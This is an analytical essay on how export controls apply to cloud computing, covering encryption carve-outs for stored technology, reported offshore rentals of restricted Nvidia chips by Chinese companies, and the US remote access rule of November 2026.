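BIS can attach conditions about users to a licence, and License Exception APP was an attempt at this. Conditions that still apply after delivery suit cloud computing much better than a single check at the border. But BIS can only attach them if a shipment needs its permission. The chips in the example went to Japan without a licence, so BIS had nothing to attach conditions to.

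A chip's location still matters. A chip in Japan is harder for a Chinese company to resell or take apart than one in Shanghai, and a government can send inspectors to the building where a chip is kept.

### A supercomputer measured in cubic feet

The EAR's definition of a supercomputer shows how closely some of the rules depend on the physical space hardware occupies. BIS added a control on goods for supercomputers in October 2022, in the same package as its first AI chip controls, and revised the package a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The control applies to supercomputers in D:5 countries and Macau.

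For this purpose, a supercomputer is a computing system that can reach 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The space is about 1,180 cubic metres, or roughly 600 square metres of floor filled with racks two metres high.

The volume limit is understandable. The parts of a traditional supercomputer exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together. Without some limit, all the office computers in a city might together count as a supercomputer.

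Nvidia lists the H100's top speed as about 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Each Japanese site has 1,000 chips, so it reaches about 67 petaflops and falls short of the threshold. Together, the two sites reach about 134 petaflops. If the provider connected all 2,000 chips as one system in a single hall, the roughly 250 servers needed would fit easily into the permitted space, and the system would meet the definition of a supercomputer. In two separate buildings, the same chips do not meet it, even though a fast link joins them and the provider runs them as one pool.

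The distance makes some difference to a customer because data moves more slowly between buildings than within one. A training run that needs all 2,000 chips to work closely together would take longer. But many jobs can be split between sites, and a customer could run half of its experiments at each. For that kind of work, the number of cubic feet the chips occupy is a very poor guide to what the customer can compute, because it reflects only how the provider has arranged them.

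The supercomputer control also takes no account of how many people use a machine or who they are. The definition of a supercomputer depends on the machine's size and speed, and the control depends on its location. If 100 customers each rented 20 chips in the single hall, each would have only about 1.3 petaflops, but the hall would still contain a supercomputer. If a company in Shanghai rented the whole hall instead, it would have the full 134 petaflops, but the control would not apply because the hall is in Japan.

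### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan

Other countries' export laws have a similar gap. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers sending software or technology out of the EU electronically and making it available electronically to people outside the EU. "Making available" is broader than what BIS treats as a transmission, and it could cover controlled software that a foreign customer can reach on a European server. But these provisions apply only to software and technology, and a customer who rents an empty server and runs its own programs receives neither from the provider.

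The EU also controls "technical assistance", which includes various technical services, when it relates to listed items and is intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A lawyer could argue that running a data centre for a missile designer is a technical service. Even if that argument succeeded, the rule would depend on the purpose of the work, much like the US restrictions on support for weapons, and would not cover ordinary AI training.

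When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept a version of the EU's older regulation. It combines this with its own Export Control Order of 2008, which covers electronic transfers and some technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction. The main question is again whether someone has sent or supplied controlled software or technology, or has knowingly helped with a forbidden use.

Japanese law matters most to the provider in the example, since its business is in Japan. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act regulates exports of goods separately from the supply of technology, including programs, to foreign countries or non-residents. Processing time on an H100 is not an exported good, and renting it out does not by itself supply the customer with technology. The subsidiary is also a Japanese company, which generally makes it a resident under the Act despite its Chinese parent. So the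 provider could have signed the contract without an export licence from either Japan or the United States.

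## What happens to controlled data and software on shared servers?

The US firm that rents storage at the two Japanese sites has the opposite problem from the Chinese subsidiary. The firm is allowed to have its product design, and the provider is allowed to have its chips. But the provider's staff, or another customer who got past the software barriers, might read the design.

The EAR control technology as well as products. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as blueprints, formulas and manuals. Sending it abroad can require a licence, just as shipping the product can. For years, a company could break this rule by saving a file on a server in another country.

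### Saving a file as an export

Saving a controlled file on a foreign server counted as an export because sending technology abroad is an export even without a buyer. Schoorl (2012), in *Clicking the “Export” Button*, a law review note, points out that a company exports its technology even when sending it to its own foreign branch. Saving the file abroad was therefore an export even if only the company's own staff in the United States opened it. A BIS official reportedly confirmed this at a conference in 2010.

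Schoorl gives the example of a chemical manufacturer that makes some products that could be turned into toxic weapons. It needs a licence to send the formulas for those products to almost any country outside Europe. If its storage provider puts a formula on a server in Mexico, the manufacturer has exported the formula to Mexico. At the time, the civil fine could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS could impose some penalties even on companies that did not know they were breaking the rules.

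The manufacturer couldn't easily get a licence either. It would have had to name the destination, but customers often didn't know where their files were, because cloud software moved them around and providers preferred to keep their server locations secret. Schoorl quotes Google's privacy counsel, who said it was "actually very hard" to answer "where's my data?"

John Villasenor's 2011 paper for Brookings gives the example of a careful American company that processes controlled data with an American provider whose servers are all in the United States. Some months later, the provider opens a site in Europe and starts sending work there during the American business day, when European machines are idle. The customer may now be breaking the law every day without either company realising it.

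In another of Villasenor's examples, a controlled program has three parts, and the provider's software runs only the first part abroad. That part just cuts data into equal blocks, as hundreds of uncontrolled programs do. The customer could argue that it has exported nothing controlled, but BIS had not explained when part of a controlled program is itself controlled.

### The foreign administrator

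A design file kept in the United States could still become a deemed export if a foreign administrator read it there. BIS's 2011 opinion had cleared the provider of responsibility. Villasenor noted that this left only the customer responsible, since the administrator was unlikely to count as exporting the file to himself. The customer could in theory have asked about the nationality of everyone on the provider's technical staff, but standard cloud contracts generally didn't mention staff nationality.

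It was also unclear whether the administrator had to read anything. Schoorl reports a view among export lawyers that the ability to open a controlled file could be enough.

### Two early proposals

Villasenor wanted providers to let customers control where their data went, perhaps for a slightly higher price, and to organise support staff so that these customers also avoided deemed exports. He advised companies with controlled products to consider private clouds. He admitted that a contract would not fully protect customers, because a provider might break it by accident or to save money, and the government could still pursue the customer. He also wanted clearer guidance from BIS, including on programs that run partly abroad.

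Schoorl disliked the idea of paying to keep data in one country. Small customers would have little bargaining power, and the restriction would give up some of the flexibility that makes clouds cheap. He also thought the server's location was the wrong thing to regulate, because hackers can attack a server from anywhere and a file stored in Russia is not automatically easier for Russians to open.

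He proposed a new licence exception under which a customer could store most controlled technology on a commercial cloud without knowing where it was. The customer would record the control-list codes of everything it uploaded. The provider would confirm in writing that it met security standards set by BIS, had no servers in Cuba, Iran or North Korea, and had made its foreign staff sign non-disclosure agreements. The exception would cover storage and any incidental access by those staff, but would exclude most missile technology. If the customer let a subsidiary in Brazil open the files, for example, the usual export rules would apply.

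I think Schoorl was right about hackers, but location matters more when the threat is a government, which can order a data centre on its territory to hand over its disks. To address this, Schoorl proposed barring customers from using a provider if they had reason to know that it would give foreign governments access. Customers would still have had to judge how a foreign government might behave and rely heavily on the provider's promises.

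### The encryption provision

BIS chose a solution that requires less trust in the provider. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) took effect that September and added a list of activities that do not count as exports at all. The list is in BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, and it includes sending or storing technology and software under four conditions:

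1. The material is unclassified.
2. It has end-to-end encryption, meaning that it stays encrypted between the originator and the recipient, and nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt it. The originator and recipient can be the same, so a company can send a file to itself through rented storage.
3. The encryption meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, or a successor to it, along with official guidance on matters such as managing keys. Other methods qualify if they are at least as effective.
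4. Nobody intentionally stores the material in a D:5 country. Data that merely passes through one over the internet doesn't count as stored there.

BIS first proposed that nobody except the intended recipient should be able to decrypt the data along the way. Companies objected that their own systems often decrypt and re-encrypt data for technical reasons. The final rule lets them do so inside a "security boundary", such as a company's internal network, but each boundary must lie within a single country, so the data must be encrypted before it crosses any border.

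Under the 2016 rule, a foreign administrator's theoretical ability to open a file does not count as a release of the technology in it. BIS explained that technology is released only when someone's inspection actually reveals it. Access to a properly encrypted file is not a release either. But a person who hands over a password, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release, needs the same permission as for handing over the technology itself. If a hacker steals the password and takes the technology, the hacker is responsible for the release, not the unwitting victim.

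Under the old approach, the customer had to know which country its file was in. Now it mainly has to know who can read the file, which is much easier if the customer encrypts the file and keeps the key. Location still matters because the rules ban storage in D:5 countries and require a security boundary to stay within one country.

Some other governments have moved in the same direction. Under British guidance from 2021, quoted in a Microsoft paper for its cloud customers (2022), the locations of the exporter and the intended recipient matter, but the location of the servers does not. The EU has not ruled formally, and Germany has interpreted the EU rules more strictly than some other member states have.

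Encryption would not solve the problem of the Chinese subsidiary. It protects a design because the people BIS worries about don't have the key. But the subsidiary is a paying customer, and the provider has to give it working access to the chips. If the subsidiary encrypted its data, the provider would only find it harder to see what the subsidiary was doing.

### Can the provider hold the key?

According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2015), the proposed rule named cloud providers among the third parties that must not be able to decrypt the data. The final rule says only "any third party". Microsoft interprets this to mean that the cloud provider can be the recipient, in which case it is not a third party and can hold a key.

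That reading is possible, but it fits poorly with BIS's stated reason for the original requirement, which was to keep readable data from outsiders "such as external service providers". A company that rents disk space usually isn't trying to send its designs to the provider.

The difference matters because the provider often controls the keys to encrypted cloud storage. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, encrypts stored data automatically, but Microsoft controls the keys unless the customer chooses otherwise. In Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carve-Out* (2020), the cybersecurity specialist Ryan Heidorn said that the organisation itself must hold the keys. He was discussing the equivalent rule for military technology, but that rule defines end-to-end encryption in a very similar way, so keeping the keys is clearly the safer choice.

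### The stricter version for military technology

The State Department controls military items under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It adopted its own encryption provision in the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), with effect from March 2020. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, follows the EAR closely but is stricter in several places:

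| Condition | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Classified material | Excluded | Excluded |
| Strength of encryption | FIPS 140-2, or something at least as effective | FIPS 140-2, or security comparable to at least AES-128, a common encryption standard |
| Barred countries | No intentional storage in D:5 | No intentional storage in countries on the ITAR's own list, or sending to people there; nothing sent from those countries |
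| Recipient | No separate condition, though letting the recipient read the data may need a licence | The originator, a US person in the United States, or someone with permission to receive the data |
| Sharing a key or password | Needs permission if the sharer knows it will lead to an unauthorised release | Needs permission for the release beforehand if it could let a foreign person read the data |

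Some companies asked the State Department to protect customers whose providers had promised by contract to keep their data out of the barred countries. The department refused and said it would review possible violations case by case. A customer may therefore still be held responsible if its provider breaks that promise.

### Working on encrypted data

A company can store an encrypted design for years without anyone reading it, but ordinary software can't do much with the design until it is decrypted, whether the task is searching a document or running a simulation. Companies asked the State Department to allow data to be decrypted in transit for virus scans and spell-checking. The department refused because the data must stay encrypted whenever it is outside an authorised security boundary.

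The ITAR go further. Using a key to make technical data readable outside the United States counts as a release, even if the user is American. Most Americans working abroad can rely on an exemption to read their own employer's data, but a company can't assume that the exemption covers a foreign cloud.

The EAR have no equivalent clause, so the position is less certain. The 2016 rule doesn't explain how a security boundary applies to a computer that someone else owns. A company might argue that a virtual machine it rents in Japan is inside its own security boundary, so it can decrypt the file there, but the provider owns the physical machine and controls the hypervisor. Even if the argument worked, the company would have put readable technology in Japan, and would probably need whatever licence that normally requires. Some newer hardware can keep data inaccessible to the provider during processing,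 but neither encryption provision mentions it.

### Choosing the region and the staff

Providers have largely adopted Villasenor's idea of letting customers choose a location. Microsoft had data centres in 30 countries in 2022 and let customers restrict all but a few services to a chosen region. Customers can also decide whether to keep a backup in a second region hundreds of miles away.

However, according to Microsoft's guidance on the EAR, the customer is responsible for choosing the region and encryption, and Microsoft does not inspect or approve what customers build. The guidance also says that Azure's only data centres in proscribed countries are in its Hong Kong region, so choosing that region for controlled data could be a serious mistake.

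Azure customers can choose the region where their data is stored, but Azure's staff include people of many nationalities, and some operate its systems from other countries. Microsoft says its engineers have no standing access to customers' data. If an engineer needs access to solve a problem, the company grants it temporarily and records it, and a service called Customer Lockbox lets the customer approve or refuse the request.

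For more sensitive work, Microsoft sells Azure Government, which in 2022 had seven dedicated regions in the United States. Screened US persons run it, and only US government bodies and qualified companies can use it. Customers still share hardware, but with a much smaller group. Microsoft says Azure Government has the same security controls as ordinary Azure, including encryption, and adds contractual promises about where the data is and who might have access.

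This arrangement suits computation better than the encryption provision does, because the data can be unencrypted as long as it stays in the United States and only US persons have access to it. But it returns to the older tests of location and nationality, and the customer cannot use cheaper or idle machines abroad.

### The US firm's design in Japan

Suppose that the US firm's design is unclassified, falls under the EAR and needs a licence for Japan.

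If the firm uploads the design without encrypting it, it is exporting the design to Japan and needs a licence. When the provider then copies the file to its second site, that is probably not another controlled transfer, because both sites are in Japan and the firm is still the only user. If the provider later opened a third site in Malaysia and copied the file there, that would be a reexport, and the firm might never hear about it.

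If the firm encrypts the file on its own premises to the required standard and keeps the only key, the upload is not an export. The copies at the second site and in Malaysia aren't exports either, because neither country is in D:5. A Chinese administrator at the Japanese provider could copy the encrypted file without receiving the design. The firm should still find out where the provider stores the file, because the firm can't intentionally store it in China, even encrypted.

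Japanese law is unlikely to stop customers from storing controlled technology on shared servers. Microsoft reports that Japan's trade ministry requires no licence when the storage is only for the customer's own use, unless the customer knows that the provider can view, obtain or use the technology.

The firm should, however, assume that it needs the licence if it rents some of the H100s to simulate how the product behaves under stress. The simulation needs the readable design, so the firm would have to send the key to Japan or decrypt the file before sending it. If an administrator from a third country actually read the design during the simulation, that could also be a deemed reexport to the administrator's home country. The firm could avoid both problems by leaving the encrypted copies in Japan and running the simulation on machines in the United States, with US persons as administrators.

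## How have companies barred from buying chips rented them instead?

The Chinese subsidiary in the example is invented, but its position is common. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly used Nvidia chips abroad that sellers would have needed a US licence to supply to them. This was generally lawful until November 2026.

### University tenders

The first well-documented rentals were small. Chinese universities and state institutes publish tenders for many of their purchases, and *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) uses those tenders to show that state-linked bodies reached restricted chips and AI models through American clouds. Verdict's summary of this Reuters report counts at least 11 such bodies over about a year. Four of them named AWS, which they accessed through Chinese intermediaries.

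Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, according to XM's *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*. Yunda Technology arranged the account. The university paid more than that for a single H100 when it bought three in 2026. A vocational college in Fujian spent 85,000 yuan.

Large companies were also renting chips inside the United States. Data Center Dynamics cites a report in The Information that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used Nvidia chips in the US through Oracle. The rules let cloud companies decide whether to allow this, and two smaller American clouds had refused to rent out H100s because doing so "seemed to go against the spirit" of the controls.

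### Whole clusters in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia

Three deals reported between November 2025 and March 2026 were far larger. All three involve Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The US does not allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China. The table combines details from PC Gamer, Tom's Hardware, Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* and Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). The original reporting came mostly from the Wall Street Journal and Barron's.

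| Reported renter | Owner of the chips | Location | Chips | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company | Jakarta | About 2,300 | About $100 million for the servers |
| Tencent | Datasection, a Tokyo cloud provider | Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 | $1.2 billion for access |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian provider | Malaysia | About 36,000, planned | About $2.5 billion for the hardware |

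INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health, got access to Nvidia chips through two other companies. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat, which reportedly already had INF Tech lined up as a customer. The racks went to Jakarta and INF Tech used them remotely, although PC Gamer wrote that the chips "made their way to China". The lawyers whom Tom's Hardware cites considered the arrangement legal because the chips were not in China.

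The evidence for Tencent is thinner. Datasection announced that its chips would serve "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers" without naming it. Barron's identified Tencent through a person who had learned of the connection from business dealings in Japan. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, also named Tencent, citing unnamed sources, and added that it dealt with Datasection through a third party. Datasection's chief executive, asked about Tencent, told Barron's "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. The figure of 15,000 chips also comes from a contract, not a count of working machines. Late deliveries delayed the Sydney site, as w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports. Datasection has since planned clusters of 5,000 chips each in Chiba, near Tokyo, and in Bangkok.

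Aolani owned about $100 million worth of hardware when the plan became public, and the new cluster for ByteDance would cost about 25 times that. Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear who is paying. According to Reuters, ByteDance wants the chips for research outside China and to serve customers around the world. Nvidia says ByteDance may use such a cluster as long as whoever builds it follows the export rules.

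The companies have used some of this computing power to train their main models. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance moved training to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia after April 2025, when the US stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China.

By 2026, Chinese demand was shaping the whole region's market. Chinese cloud and platform companies account for 30% of demand from the largest cloud companies in East and South-East Asia outside mainland China, according to McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover*. This includes ordinary cloud services for local customers, so it does not measure demand for restricted chips. Caixin Global (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and server operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five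 to seven years. Local governments may slow this expansion for their own reasons. In September 2026, Thailand suspended construction of 49 data centres while it drafted rules on resource use and safety, according to Fortune (2026).

### Rental, smuggling and front companies

In a lawful rental before November 2026, an independent provider bought the chips, kept them outside China and sold time on them. Smuggling means sending the chips to China without a licence. A front company is harder to spot because it looks like an independent provider but belongs to a restricted company or buys chips for one. Even if the chips never leave Malaysia, the seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese.

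Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, shows how hard these can be to tell apart in practice, even though the difference is clear on paper.

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs data reported by Thairath. More than half were Blackwell chips. Its customers included Alibaba, which the research firm SemiAnalysis considers the main one. SemiAnalysis could not get access to Megaspeed's cloud to test it (Nanos, Nishball and Patel, *MegaSpeed*). On these facts alone, Megaspeed's rental business would be lawful.

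In October 2025 the New York Times published an investigation into whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China or given Chinese companies remote access to them, as Tom's Hardware recounts. Other reporting, reposted by MEXC, found that Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centres, although customs data implied more than 68,000. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference. The gap is suspicious but doesn't prove smuggling, because chips can sit in a warehouse for months until a data centre has power.

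The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In a joint statement reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Commerce and the Justice Department confirmed a criminal investigation. According to the statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, and federal agents inspected the company that month. The departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not an accusation of a particular crime. Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026) explains that Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases.

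Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. Nvidia says the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". The continuing criminal investigation suggests that the US government still considers the matter open.

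In December 2026 Reuters published details of Megaspeed's internal records. The records cover transactions worth $13.3 billion and, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026), 110 contracts approved in 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026) puts Apex's deposits at $3.6 billion and lists an $804 million order for newer Blackwell servers from a supplier linked to Inspur. Apex's agreements for computing capacity run through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

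The $13.3 billion includes contracts, loans and refundable deposits, and about $300 million of it is agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it doesn't measure how many chips Megaspeed bought.

The deposits are more revealing, because a customer that pays billions of dollars in advance and reserves the machines for years takes on much of an owner's usual risk. Cloud providers everywhere ask large customers for commitments, so this doesn't make Megaspeed a front for Alibaba. But the legal position depended on who owned the chips and where they were, and the records mostly show who was paying. The same servers in Malaysia could be a lawful rental, a purchase that needed a licence, if someone else really controlled the company that bought them, or a shipment on its way to China.

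Megaspeed rented some of its data centre space from a company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, which later removed Megaspeed. At those sites, one company owned the building, a second owned the servers and a third used them.

Chips are also smuggled on a large scale, partly in the same countries. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had sent China computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes trade data in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Estimates of China's computing power have to count smuggled chips separately from rented ones.

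### How much do Chinese companies rent?

The best estimates are around a million H100-equivalents, but they are very uncertain. A chip is converted to H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5. This measure leaves out memory, which matters a lot for running trained models.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gave each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, and a program repeatedly drew a value from each range and added them up. The inputs were:

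- clusters built for Chinese companies abroad, including those of Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia. INF Tech's has a narrow range because its chip count is known, and the largest uncertainty is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia
- rented capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tenders and press reports
- a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered

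The median result was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, though the multiplier behind these figures is mostly a guess. The median is more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for China in total, and more than Chinese companies have got from domestic chips, legal imports or smuggling alone.

A second ChinaTalk analyst started instead from how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but only weakly supports the rental figure, because the second method produces only a total. The analyst also concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

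King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is the sum of what journalists have reported. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left about 16 million, removing the capacity that American AI laboratories use left 11 million, and sorting through the remaining buyers left about 9 million. China would reach the upper bound only if it rented every chip on the market. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound if the press reports are accurate.

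The three deals in the table total about 53,000 chips, or roughly 133,000 H100-equivalents. Even if every planned chip is running, that is about an eighth of ChinaTalk's median estimate. Most of the estimate therefore comes from clusters with no public chip count.

ChinaTalk also argues that long-distance delays probably make this capacity unsuitable for large-scale training. This seems doubtful, because the chips in a training run need fast links to each other but not to the engineers, who can work in Beijing while the chips run in Johor. The reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in South-East Asia also suggest that such training is feasible.

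### Military users

The clearest evidence concerns Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles. The US put it on the Entity List in 2001. In 2026 the university signed five contracts to rent computing power from Chinese suppliers, according to the Reuters report *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026).

Two of the contracts, from January, gave the university's cybersecurity school seven months on servers with eight Nvidia H200s each, to adapt AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, almost exactly what the university later paid to buy one H200. Another contract, worth 375,000 yuan, required at least 24 of the older A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

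The records contain little information about where the servers were. BIS began considering H200 sales to China only that same January, so in the first two contracts the chips were probably either abroad or in China without a licence. If they were in China, the university was renting smuggled goods, which is a different problem from a foreign data centre selling computing time to Chinese customers.

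Other military-linked bodies have looked for similar chips. Reuters found a tender from Beihang University, another blacklisted institution with a history of defence research, to rent H200-level computing power. The Chinese air force's medical university instead sought to buy eight H200s for medical AI and biosurveillance. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN investigation into six blacklisted universities that also reportedly bought restricted chips rather than renting them.

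Institutions with military ties rent small numbers of restricted chips. The published records don't connect any of the large offshore clusters to a military job. They also don't show what the university in Xi'an was simulating, and airflow calculations could be for a missile or a wind turbine.

In a letter to senators published by ARI (2026), four advocates of tighter controls argue that Chinese developers can train models on rented chips and that these models serve the military. They cite a study of Chinese military contracts for AI in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership. The study is good evidence that the military buys from civilian companies, which is a reasonable ground for concern, but it doesn't show that those companies trained models on rented chips. They may have used chips in China or done no large-scale training.

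### What private contracts hide

Public tenders exist because the buyers are public bodies. ByteDance, Tencent and most of the providers that serve them don't have to publish their contracts. Information about the largest deals comes from a few newspapers citing unnamed sources. Dozens of other outlets repeat these reports, so a long list of articles may contain only one piece of evidence.

Physical evidence can indicate a data centre's size but not who uses it. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* uses satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that one site in Johor holds the equivalent of 584,000 H100s. That is more than half of ChinaTalk's figure for all the computing power China rents, but Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that Chinese companies own also exclude offshore rental.

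Rentals inside the United States are even less visible. Tan thinks they probably happen, but that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. The providers could answer much of this from their billing records. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

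## What does the US remote access rule of November 2026 change?

Since 19 November 2026, a data centre's choice of customers can determine whether its chips need a US export licence. Section 744.24 of the EAR, the main part of BIS's remote access rule, applies to anyone supplying AI chips to a data centre. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than a certain amount of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, gives its purpose as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on shipments. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is simply what the US government now calls AI in official documents, following an executive order.)

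Companies still need licences only for exporting, reexporting or transferring chips, but they now have to consider who will use the chips remotely. Because renting out a chip does not count as an export, the rule is harder to apply to chips that are already installed, and it seems to leave out chips in the United States altogether.

### Who needs a licence

This test applies to chips exported to a data centre in any foreign country. The change therefore affects data centres in countries such as Japan, if enough of their computing power goes to companies from countries under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the new restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries themselves, but chips for those countries already needed a licence.

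According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), section 744.24 covers chips under entry 3A090, computers under 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. The section leaves out high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processors, which has its own paragraph in 3A090.

A company can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. Under the EAR's *de minimis* rule, American parts often don't count if they make up a small share of a foreign product's value, but section 744.24 has no such allowance. If a Japanese manufacturer put Nvidia chips in its own servers, the chips would still count, however little of the servers' value came from the United States.

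The restriction applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. The EAR defines knowledge broadly, and a supplier can't avoid the restriction by deliberately not finding out. BIS also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from a D:5 country or Macau.

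A customer counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. The Japanese subsidiary in the example is restricted because its parent is in China. The rule also covers computing power provided "to or for" such a company, directly or indirectly. If a contractor in Singapore trained a model on behalf of a company in Beijing, the computing power would be for the Beijing company even though the contractor held the account.

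The location of a company's headquarters is easier to check than the purpose of a computation, but it doesn't reliably show who benefits from the computation. A Chinese investor with 40% of a Singapore start-up isn't necessarily its ultimate parent, so the start-up may not be restricted even if a provider discovers the investment. A company that moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore might also avoid the restrictions, although BIS could dispute whether the move was genuine.

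### What counts towards the threshold

The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The wording supports counting only the computing power that restricted companies receive, rather than the total power of a data centre's chips. BIS describes data centres that provide "access to a significant volume of computing power to or for an entity" with a restricted headquarters or parent. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) and Morrison Foerster all read the 12 million as an amount provided to such companies.

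The Japanese provider's 2,000 H100s have a total TPP of 31.6 million, so under the broader reading, which counts everything in the data centres, renting a single server to a Chinese company would put the provider over the limit. The narrower reading counts the subsidiary's 800 chips and any that the reseller passes on to restricted companies, but not the university's.

About 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s, exceed 12 million TPP. The table compares some of the rentals already described with this threshold. It counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, so the Blackwell figures are rough.

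| Rental | Approximate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with eight H200s each, like those a Chinese military-linked university rented | 0.25 million | 2% |
| The invented subsidiary's 400 H100s at one site | 6.3 million | 53% |
| The subsidiary's 800 H100s at both sites | 12.6 million | 105% |
| INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, about 2,300 Blackwells | 91 million | 8 times |
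| Tencent's reported 15,000 Blackwells in Osaka and Sydney | 590 million | 49 times |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia | 1,420 million | 119 times |

The reported commercial deals are so far above the threshold that small errors in the chip counts hardly matter. The military-linked university's rentals are far below it, so the new rule would not cover them, though older restrictions might apply because the university is on the Entity List.

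That fits BIS's stated aim of limiting computing power that could train or run advanced AI models. It fits less well with BIS's concern about weapons, since the same university asked for only 24 older chips to simulate structures and fluid flow. A threshold low enough to cover that work would probably also cover thousands of ordinary customers.

TPP also measures speed, so it doesn't reflect how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company could stay under the limit by renting 750 H100s for a year, and it would get about 137 times as much computing time as one that exceeded the limit by renting 1,000 for a weekend. Even in three months, 750 H100s working at 40% of their top speed could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

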